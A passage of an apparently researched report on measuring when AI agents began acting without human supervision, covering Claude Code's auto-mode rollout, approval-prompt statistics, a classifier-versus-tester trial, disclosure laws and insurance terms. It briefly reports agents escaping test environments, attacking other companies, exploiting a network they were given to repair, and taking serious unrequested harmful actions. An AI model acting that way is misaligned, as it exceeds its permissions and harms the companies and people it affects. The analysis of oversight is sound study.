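The newest value in each report was at most about two months old, but the earlier values were first published alongside it. Interventions at Anthropic began falling in August 2025, and outsiders learned of it only six months later. If internal use led the shift in some other sector by eight months, outsiders would have had two months of warning left.

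Anthropic doesn't give the date when auto mode became its internal default, so outsiders can't calculate how long this was before the public change in August 2026. That is probably the most useful gap between internal and public practice to measure, because both dates concern the same setting in the same product.

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic plans to release its index regularly, but most of the other figures come from one-off posts. Even formal reports can miss the newest model. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not Mythos Preview, which staff were using by March. METR also warned that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from staff surveys. That is a reason for caution about the March poll, in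 which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output.

Outside inspectors can't always publish the evidence they see inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The same commentary argues that the acceleration is much clearer once unreleased internal models are included. This concerns the pace of research rather than human review, but anyone who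 watches only public models could miss a change in either.

### What developers have to disclose

Evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Governments have begun to write disclosure rules but did not design them to show when supervision of agents changes.

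California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of those risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders can read how a company intends to manage internal use but not how much of it there is.

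The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, including how they have used the model to develop other models. The report doesn't go to the public, and it is due before the model goes on the market, by which time the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires developers to count actions that took effect without human review.

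In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the British AI safety organization Apollo Research argued that a company could use its most capable systems to accelerate its own research while outsiders knew little about them. A system with harmful aims could then go unnoticed, or the company could gain a great deal of power without any outside check. Apollo recommended that developers share information about internal deployment with governments and selected outside parties. The think tank IFP has since recommended that Congress require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated AI R&D. OpenAI also wants the law to require companies, including itself, to report publicly on their progress toward self-improving AI.

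Securities law may force companies to disclose some information sooner. In August 2026, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI was doubling the speed of its research (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early November Anthropic had stated in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. An S-1 is an awkward source for an indicator because a company files one only when it plans to sell shares, but investors can sue over false statements in it.

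The main argument against fuller disclosure is that it would help competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable for research methods and results, but much weaker for a monthly count of consequential actions and the share that a person reviewed, which would reveal little about how to train a model. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and those evaluators could check such a count without publishing the records behind it.

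### Whether customers follow

Even a complete internal record might be a poor guide to what ordinary customers will do, because a hospital or an insurer may share none of the developer's circumstances. A developer's staff know the model's weaknesses and can ask the people who trained it for help. They also have a commercial reason to rely on their own product, and they work mostly on software, which they can test before release. At Anthropic, a monitor also checks every agent action on the main internal platform.

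The public data can't show whether fields where work is harder to check will follow the same path as software, because those data also come largely from software. In early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic considers the question open.

Outside developers are also adopting agents, but from a much lower level. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The Next Web puts Claude Code's share of public commits (saved code changes) on GitHub at 4.5% in mid-2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. The comparison is rough because one figure counts commits and the other counts code, and the GitHub figure excludes private projects and other companies'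 agents. The gap is so large that internal use was probably still well ahead, although both figures cover only writing code, not reviewing it.

Some customers have also been quick to give up approval prompts. Garner Health had made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees before Anthropic changed the public setting. One company is weak evidence about other customers, but it suggests that a company can adopt this practice without having built the model itself.

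A fair test of whether internal use is a leading indicator would apply the same measure inside and outside the developer. An analyst could record when Anthropic's staff first averaged 3.3 interventions per session on a given kind of task, and when customers in software, banking and health care reached the same average. If the delays were similar, internal use would be a good leading indicator for all three industries. If software companies followed within months while hospitals showed no change, it would be a leading indicator only for software.

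## Product defaults and the permissions users grant

A new product default reaches even customers who have made no decision about supervision. Outsiders can also date it more precisely than most other indicators, because vendors number their releases. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in steps during 2026, and most of the steps can be dated to within a few days.

### From approval prompts to automated review

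In March 2026, Claude Code still asked users by default to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes these settings as "purposefully conservative", but they meant that users could not start a long task and leave it running unattended. Some users had already turned off all the approval prompts with a setting called bypass mode. Others ran the agent in a sandbox, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability.

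Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions before they run, arrived as another option on March 24. At first, only Team plan customers could use it, and an administrator had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic added the individual Pro plan in May. In June, it let customers who reach Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds opt in (Anthropic, 2026). By July, those customers could select auto mode without opting in first, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026).

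A smaller change in July lasted only a few days. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a version released on July 1 in which the agent waited 60 seconds after asking its user a question, then carried on without an answer. Anthropic withdrew this default, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. The timer applied to questions about how to proceed, not to permission prompts, but it still gave users less control. An analyst who checked the settings once a month could easily have missed it.

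On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and those who had pinned one would see no change. Enterprise customers, and those who pay for Claude through the API or a cloud provider, would have about a month longer before the change.

In early September, Claude Code still started in manual mode for customers on Amazon's cloud unless someone had configured it otherwise, as Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* found. Anthropic released version 2.1.283 between September 24 and 28. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that this version made auto mode the default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

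| Customers | Could choose auto mode from | New sessions start in auto mode from |
|---|---|---|
| Team plan | March 24, 2026 | August 14 |
| Pro plan | May 18–22 | August 14 |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | June 1–5 | September 24–28 |

The option therefore came before the default by about 20 weeks on the Team plan, 12 weeks on the Pro plan and 16 weeks on the cloud platforms. Anyone who treated the option as a signal would have had three to five months of warning. But all three gaps come from one company's rollout of one feature, so they count as a single case.

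The Enterprise default is less clear. According to *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward. But on October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organizations. The most likely explanation is that Enterprise customers already have the new default in the terminal and VS Code but not in the other apps. Anthropic announced no further change in the November entries of its *Release notes*. Administrators can also set another mode or turn auto mode off, so a company's staff may not get the official default.

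A new default takes effect when a customer installs the software version that includes it, but the customer may not notice until much later. On November 23, about eight weeks after the release, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) still presented the change as news and warned that it may have loosened teams' safeguards "without anyone signing off on it". This is plausible, because a company that had never set a permission mode would have received the new one with a routine update. An analyst who relied on such commentary would have dated the change about two months too late.

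### Permissions before the new default

Many users had loosened their own settings long before August. The best early evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 study of interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The study also used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified most of the material because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

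New Claude Code users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust and to users changing the settings of a product that asks for approval by default.

Some of the rise may instead reflect which users remained in the data. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. These users may have been unusually permissive from the start. An analyst would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th to separate the two explanations.

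Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic sees the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Interruptions per turn can nearly double without people interrupting any more often per action, because some turns contain more actions than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, found that a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If new and experienced users resemble these novices and experts, new users interrupted about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times.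 The comparison is rough, because this study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their time with the product.

Turn length also gave different signals depending on which turns Anthropic looked at. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects the decline was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people had returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds throughout.

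On the public API, 73% of the sampled tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic considers this an upper bound because its manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they didn't. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

The 73% figure is little help in judging human involvement in consequential actions, because only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. People could have been involved in all or none of those calls, and the overall figure could still have been 73%. The breakdown by difficulty is somewhat more informative, since people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If companies give agents harder work, human involvement may fall even though nobody changes a setting.

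In the study of 400,000 sessions, which ran from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Over the same months, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Deploying software is more likely to affect a live system than repairing a file on a programmer's own machine, so agents probably had more opportunities to take consequential actions. The study excludes non-interactive use, where usually nobody is present to answer a prompt.

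### Approvals, bypasses and standing rules

When Anthropic announced the new default, it also reported that the 97% approval rate for permission prompts was up from 93% in its March account, and that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through prompts but do read plans. That is probably right, but a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. Users may also reject a safe plan because it could be better.

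Users' settings are stronger evidence, because people who change a setting have chosen to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of the rules were broad. About 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent.

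A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, with permission checks off. 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once, but a single past use is a poor measure of current practice. The 25% of sessions can't be added to the 49.5% of users, because the units differ and someone with a standing rule may also use bypass mode.

When auto mode is on, Claude Code sets aside standing rules that are broad enough to let commands skip the classifier, which adds a check for users who had such rules. The new default also increased oversight for people who had used bypass mode and accepted the change, since they went from no review to automated review. It reduced oversight for people who had approved every command, because they lost the prompts.

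### The trial of 1,053 testers

Anthropic defended the new default mainly on safety grounds, and its most widely quoted evidence is a trial of human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

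The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding these testers' approval to auto mode would have improved the result by about half a percentage point. The testers also grew less attentive, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

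Anthropic commissioned this trial and gains from the result, because it sells Claude Code and agents that don't stop for approval can do more work. Anthropic reports that customers on business plans who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although the most enthusiastic users may have adopted auto mode first. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, makes the commercial case that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

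The design has weaknesses too. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than an engineer responsible for a customer database, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Even so, the gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be explained entirely by inattentive testers. The comparison also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, and some of those blocks may have been unnecessary.

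Real sessions gave a similar but weaker result. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users picked their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did, and flagged sessions are far from typical.

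Independent commentators mostly accepted that people approve prompts too readily, but they were less sure about relying on a program instead. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he "absolutely" believed auto mode was better than constant requests for approval. He also pointed out that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Aleinikov recommends auto mode for most work, along with explicit rules and a sandbox.

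Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic still advises people using auto mode to review high-risk changes, such as those to production systems. Users who keep the default and ignore this advice may leave those changes to the classifier.

### Does automated review count as supervision?

Review by a classifier does not count as supervision under the definition of the reference event, but there is a good case for counting it. The classifier checks an action before it takes effect, and in the trial it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. It would be odd to call a session supervised when someone approved every prompt by reflex but not when an effective program reviewed it.

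The case for saying no is that a person can do more than catch dangerous commands. An engineer may know that a customer is about to run a demonstration, or that a colleague still needs an old file, and the classifier may not have this information. A person who approves an action can also be held responsible for it. Many customers rely on the same classifier, so one blind spot could affect all of them at once, whereas inattentive people tend to miss different things. The classifier is by default another Claude model, according to Aleinikov, so it might make some of the same mistakes as the agent.

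The choice between these answers can reverse the conclusion about when the shift happened. Suppose a company runs 100 agent sessions a day, each with one consequential action. Before the new default, staff approve the action in 75 sessions and use bypass mode in the other 25. Afterwards, staff approve it manually in 15 sessions, automated review covers it in 70, and staff use bypass mode in the other 15.

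| What counts as supervision | Unsupervised before | Unsupervised after |
|---|---|---|
| Only review by a person | 25% | 85% |
| Review by a person or a program | 25% | 15% |

The company has passed the halfway mark if only human supervision counts, but has moved further away from it if supervision by a program counts too. The reference event uses the stricter rule, which counts only human supervision. That rule also has the advantage that a vendor can't change the result by improving its classifier. An analyst should still publish the share with no review of any kind alongside this figure, because that share is a better measure of danger.

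A fall in the number of prompts is not a reliable substitute for either share. Claude Code still asks about some actions in auto mode, including certain dangerous deletions and any tool that an organization has set to require approval. In September, Anthropic changed the prompt for dangerous deletions so that it waits two minutes and then refuses the command, which lets an unattended session continue. In November, it added a setting that refuses any action that would otherwise wait for permission. An agent with this setting may run all night without a prompt, but it won't take the actions that needed a person's approval. Under the short-lived timer of July 1, by contrast, the agent went ahead when nobody answered.

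### Codex and other agents

By July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex also offered automated review, through its Auto-review mode, and had a Full Access mode. Both modes appeared in a security test that Anthropic commissioned, but their existence doesn't show which one a new Codex user gets by default. Claude Code's auto mode launched in March and did not become the default for anyone on the public plans until almost five months later, so an analyst who treated the launch as a change of default would have dated the change too early.

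Comparing products by the names of their modes is also risky. "Auto" could mean that a program reviews every action, that it reviews only some, or that nothing reviews them. To compare Codex with Claude Code, an analyst would need a dated copy of each product's documentation and would record the starting mode for each plan, who or what reviews actions, and which actions always go to a person. If a product's starting mode is unknown, it shouldn't count toward the share of agents that act without asking by default.

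On November 4, Anthropic changed the setup tool for Managed Agents, its service for companies that build their own agents, so that a new agent's built-in tools get automated review by default. This loosened supervision if the tools previously waited for a person's approval, but added an automated check if they previously ran without review. With this change and the October change to the Claude apps, Anthropic altered several defaults within three months, and an analyst should group them as one case.

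### Late for some users, early for others

The August default came after many experienced users had already changed their habits. Many had been running the agent with full auto-approval since 2025, and by June about half of command-line users had a standing rule. According to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said in August that his team had already used auto mode exclusively for many months.

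Cautious users had made no such change. Half of command-line users had no standing rule in June, and three-quarters of interactive sessions didn't start in bypass mode. The new default applied to people who preferred to approve each step before they had chosen to switch. It also applied to people who had never considered the question, which is why Vonk (2026), who had chosen auto mode himself in June, calls the August change "a different conversation" from his own preference in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*.

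The staged rollout offers an unusually good way to measure the effect of the default itself. From August 14 until late September, sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode, while most Enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how the share of consequential actions taken without supervision changed in each group over that period.

Suppose that the share rose from 40% to 70% on the individual and Team plans, and from 30% to 35% among Enterprise and cloud customers. The second group's rise suggests that the first group's share would have risen by about five points anyway, so the default would account for about 25 of its 30 points. This comparison would be far better evidence than the date alone, but it would give only an estimate, because large companies differ from individual programmers and some Enterprise administrators had already made auto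 mode the default for their staff.

The new default also changes what one of the older series measures. Until August, the share of sessions with full auto-approval reflected, at least in part, how many users had chosen to stop approving actions. Now a new user's first session can run without manual approval because that is the default setting. If Anthropic repeats its February study, the figure for new users could jump far above 20% even if trust hasn't grown. It would probably be more useful to track what share of users switch back to manual approval, and for what kind of work.

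## Contracts and insurance

When an agent sends the wrong refund or deletes a customer's records, contracts divide the cost between the vendor and the company using the agent, and insurance lets that company pass on some of its share. Vendors publish many of their terms, and US insurers file many of their policy forms with state regulators, so outsiders can put dates on both. But most of the AI wording that appeared in 2025 and 2026 concerns AI in general, and only a few clauses deal with whether a person has to approve an agent's actions.

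### Terms that make the customer pay

Meta's new Commercial Terms, effective October 30, 2026, replace terms from March 2024. They govern business use of Meta's products, including ads, Facebook pages and WhatsApp Business accounts, and a business accepts them by continuing to use the products. According to National Law Review, they make customers "solely responsible" for the risks and output of Meta's AI features. Meta's Business AI Terms also require customers to indemnify the company (cover its losses and legal fees) when someone brings a claim over a customer's AI agent.

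If a shop's agent on WhatsApp promises a buyer a refund that the shop doesn't offer, the buyer can complain to the shop. If the buyer also makes a claim against Meta, the shop may have to pay for Meta's defense. Meta built the model and controls it, but its terms exclude liability for the shop's lost profits as far as the law allows. A court might not enforce all of these terms, depending on their exact wording, the claim and the local law.

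These terms make it fairly clear who is expected to pay, but they are much less informative about supervision. A vendor that expects its agents to act alone has a reason to shift liability, because nobody will catch the mistakes, but so does a vendor that expects customers to check every message, because it will regard an unchecked message as the customer's fault. National Law Review notes that this division of responsibility is already familiar to users of large language models, most of whom were using them long before agents could do much.

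Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of vendors whose agents mostly act unsupervised have such a clause, and so do 85% of vendors whose agents mostly wait for approval. An analyst who considers the two kinds of vendor equally likely, and then finds the clause, should raise the probability of unsupervised agents only from 50% to about 51%.

The clause could also increase or reduce supervision. A shop that has to cover the loss may start approving its agent's messages, but a vendor that covers none of it has less reason to build in an approval step.

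### Terms that require a person's approval

A clause that requires human approval, or removes that requirement, is much better evidence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains such a clause. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It applies to everyone who uses Claude, including companies that access it through a cloud provider.

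The requirement covers recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone receives it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. To qualify, the reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a license where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the individual concerned must be told that AI was involved.

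A bank that follows the policy can't let a Claude agent refuse loans by itself. If Anthropic dropped credit from the list, the bank's contract with Anthropic would allow this the next day. In the earlier example, suppose that only 10% of vendors with mostly unsupervised agents require human approval, compared with 60% of the others. Finding that a vendor requires approval should then lower the probability that its agents are mostly unsupervised from 50% to about 14%.

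The calculation only makes sense for one kind of action at a time. Anthropic requires a person to review a loan refusal but has made automated review the default for most Claude Code users, so it doesn't fit entirely in either group. Its high-risk requirements exclude business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual, as well as carrying out a decision a person has already made. An agent that merges code or deletes a test database therefore needs no approval under these rules. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, but that is a liability clause like Meta's.

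Even in the high-risk areas, a decision can go ahead without review if it is wholly favorable to the individual and the law permits it. Such decisions include paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, and granting a public benefit, but a partial approval doesn't qualify. An insurer's agent might handle 1,000 claims in a month, pay 700 of them in full by itself, and pass the other 300 to staff because it proposes to reduce or deny them. The insurer would be complying with the policy even though 70% of its agent's consequential actions were unsupervised. The exemption is sensible for a policy that aims to protect individuals, because being paid rarely harms them, but the insurer can still lose money on claims it should have refused.

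Anthropic has a different rule for machinery that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, such as a vehicle or an industrial press. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and its limits on speed or force can't depend on the model. Even with these precautions, the machine's movements count as unsupervised because nobody approves them first.

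The requirements have become broader in one respect. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited them to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses. An employer could have argued that ranking job applicants for its own personnel department was not consumer-facing, but the 2026 policy expressly lists the ranking of candidates. So within about three months, Anthropic moved Claude Code users away from human approval by default and widened its requirement for human review of decisions about people. An analyst who recorded only one of these changes would misjudge the company's direction.

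Outsiders also can't tell how many customers comply. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend an account, but it would be hard to tell from a model's output whether a loan officer had read it. Because the policy says "meaningfully", a loan officer who approves every refusal by reflex breaks it, even though those approvals count as supervision when dating the shift. The published policy is not always the whole contract, since Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers. A change in the published terms therefore gives a firm date for a change in what a vendor permits, but practice may have changed much earlier or not at all.

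### The standard AI exclusions

Many US insurers assemble their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies include these forms, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), which describes a study by the research organization RAND. Verisk filed three exclusions for generative AI with regulators in July 2025. A public description followed in October, and insurers could use the exclusions from January 2026.

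All three forms amend commercial general liability insurance, which covers ordinary claims by outsiders, such as a visitor who is hurt on a company's premises. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's own summary of them:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The last category includes defamation.
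- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that insures a company's products and completed work.

The insurer W.R. Berkley went much further in 2025 with what the industry calls an absolute exclusion. It applies to policies that protect directors and officers, cover professional errors, or insure the managers of benefit plans. It excludes almost any use or development of AI, as well as a company's AI policies, staff training and public statements about AI. According to Hinton, executives would have no cover if shareholders sued them for exaggerating what the company's AI could do or for failing to disclose its use.

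Filing an exclusion with a regulator allows an insurer to use it but doesn't require it to. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that the insurance group AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In July 2026, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that insurers were increasingly filing to use the ISO forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them and noted that any new form attracts a lot of interest. The opinion piece *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by November more than 60 property and casualty groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all were using them.

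Artzt and deVadoss claim in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have already adopted the ISO wording or something broader. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Verisk, which wrote the forms, could not give an adoption figure in July, and RAND had no adoption data in September. Artzt and deVadoss are most likely counting filings. An analyst should date filing and use separately, just as the launch of Claude Code's auto mode is dated separately from when it became the default. The figure of sixty groups also comes without the total number of groups, and a few of the sixty may write far more policies than all the rest.

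### Why exclusions are a weak sign of autonomy

The ISO exclusions apply to generative AI in general. If an employee publishes an advertisement written by a chatbot and a competitor sues for defamation, the exclusion could apply even though the employee reviewed and approved the text. An insurer worried only about chatbots would have as much reason to use the forms as one worried about agents. Much of the legal risk seems to have little to do with agents, since 60% of the generative-AI lawsuits RAND examined concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

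The exclusions also miss many of the losses agents are likely to cause. A payment to the wrong supplier involves no injury, property damage or defamation, so general liability insurance probably wouldn't have covered it anyway. A company could therefore let its agents make every payment unsupervised without much change in its exposure under these forms. Berkley's exclusion is more relevant to financial losses, but it is so broad that it applies equally to supervised and unsupervised agents.

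Renewal dates can also distort the trend in exclusions. An insurer generally changes a customer's wording when the policy comes up for renewal, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) warns policyholders that they may lose cover at that point. Suppose an insurer decides on January 1 to add an exclusion to all its policies, which last 12 months and renew evenly through the year. Half the policies will have the exclusion by the end of June, and all of them by the end of December. The chart would rise steadily over those 12 months, although the insurer made a single decision and its customers may have used their agents in the same way throughout. If most policies renewed in January, the same decision would look like a sudden change.

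Some writers nevertheless think insurance has an important effect on how fast companies adopt AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that for many US businesses an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited". If so, exclusions would delay unsupervised use of AI at many companies, not only at unusually cautious ones.

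This effect depends on companies knowing what their policies exclude. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says many companies have lost AI cover without realizing it. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, so she has an interest in making the gap sound large. But if she is even partly right, many exclusions can't have made companies more cautious about agents yet, because the people who decide how to use agents haven't noticed them, though a refused claim would probably alert them.

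RAND inferred by elimination from the filings that most insurers have neither excluded AI nor expressly covered it. A policyholder may reasonably expect an ordinary policy to cover a loss caused by AI, but whether it does will depend on wording that wasn't written with AI in mind. The industry calls this "silent" cover. An outsider can learn almost nothing about supervision from it, and because it is so common, a count of exclusions describes only a minority of insurers.

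### Policies that expressly cover AI losses

Affirmative cover began to appear before the standard exclusions did:

| Insurer or provider | Date | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | March 2024 | An addition to cyber policies for AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes |
| AXA XL | Late 2024 | An addition for companies that develop their own AI applications, covering poisoned training data and some legal violations |
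| Armilla | April 2025 | A separate AI policy, with limits of $25 million by January 2026 |
| AIUC | February 2026 | Backing for a policy taken out by the voice-AI company ElevenLabs |

Munich Re also covers companies that develop or use AI against losses from models that underperform, invent facts or show bias. These products differ so much that the earliest date means little. Coalition's March 2024 addition, for example, covers losses when an employee obeys a faked video of the chief executive, which can happen without an AI agent. The policies from Armilla and AIUC are more relevant to agent autonomy, because the insured system may be an agent whose mistake causes the loss.

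Armilla presents its cover that way. Phil Dawson, its head of AI policy and partnerships, told Newsmax in *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) that companies use advanced AI to "replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". He described a commercial real estate firm that tried to insure its agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy. If that is typical, some companies want cover for agents that do an employee's job, and ordinary insurance doesn't provide it. But Armilla sells special policies, and one firm's experience is weak evidence of demand.

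Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before it offers cover and checks the customer's risk management against international standards. It declines applications focused on mental health and anything connected with medical diagnosis, so its willingness to insure agents in one field doesn't show that it considers agents safe in general. The insurance broker Founder Shield writes AI malfunctions into professional policies and, for an extra charge, can extend them to mistakes such as an AI system ordering far too much stock. Such an order is a consequential action by an agent, but the cover could presumably apply whether or not an employee had approved it.

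Forecasts of the market's size also vary by forecaster. Michael von Gablenz, who heads AI insurance at Munich Re, thinks the market could overtake cyber insurance. The consultancy Deloitte projects up to $4.8 billion in annual AI insurance premiums worldwide by 2032, about a sixth of the $28 billion Munich Re expects for cyber insurance by 2030. Von Gablenz must therefore have a much later date or a much larger market in mind. Neither AI forecast separates agents from other AI.

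Affirmative cover is also harder to count than exclusions. RAND found no separate AI policies in the filings of admitted insurers, which submit their forms to state regulators. Policies like Armilla's evidently reach customers by another route, so someone who searched only the filings would find plenty of exclusions and might wrongly conclude that nobody was willing to sell separate AI policies.

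### Changes to cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have mostly taken a different approach from general liability insurers. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 27, 2026) reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording, but were mostly clarifying how existing cover applied to AI instead of adding exclusions. The article drew on interviews with eight executives at major companies and with analysts. It followed disclosures by AI developers that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies.

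Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) similarly reports that leading cyber insurers were adding wording to confirm that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. But a policy with an overall limit of $5 million might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. In November, Phillips complained that many insurers had chosen either blanket exclusions or silence. However, his figure of 60 groups covers property and casualty filings of all kinds, so it doesn't contradict what the cyber executives told Reuters. AI exclusions do not yet appear to be common in cyber policies.

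These insurers have something to gain from reassuring customers. QBE calls AI a "risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", which suits a company that already sells cyber cover. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker, and Armilla sells insurance for those cases.

Ramakrishnan has a point, though. A typical cyber policy covers a security event, such as a thief using a stolen password. Reuters describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to repair weaknesses. The agent instead exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. There is no hacker, and the agent has permission to be on the network, so the insurer could argue that no security event took place.

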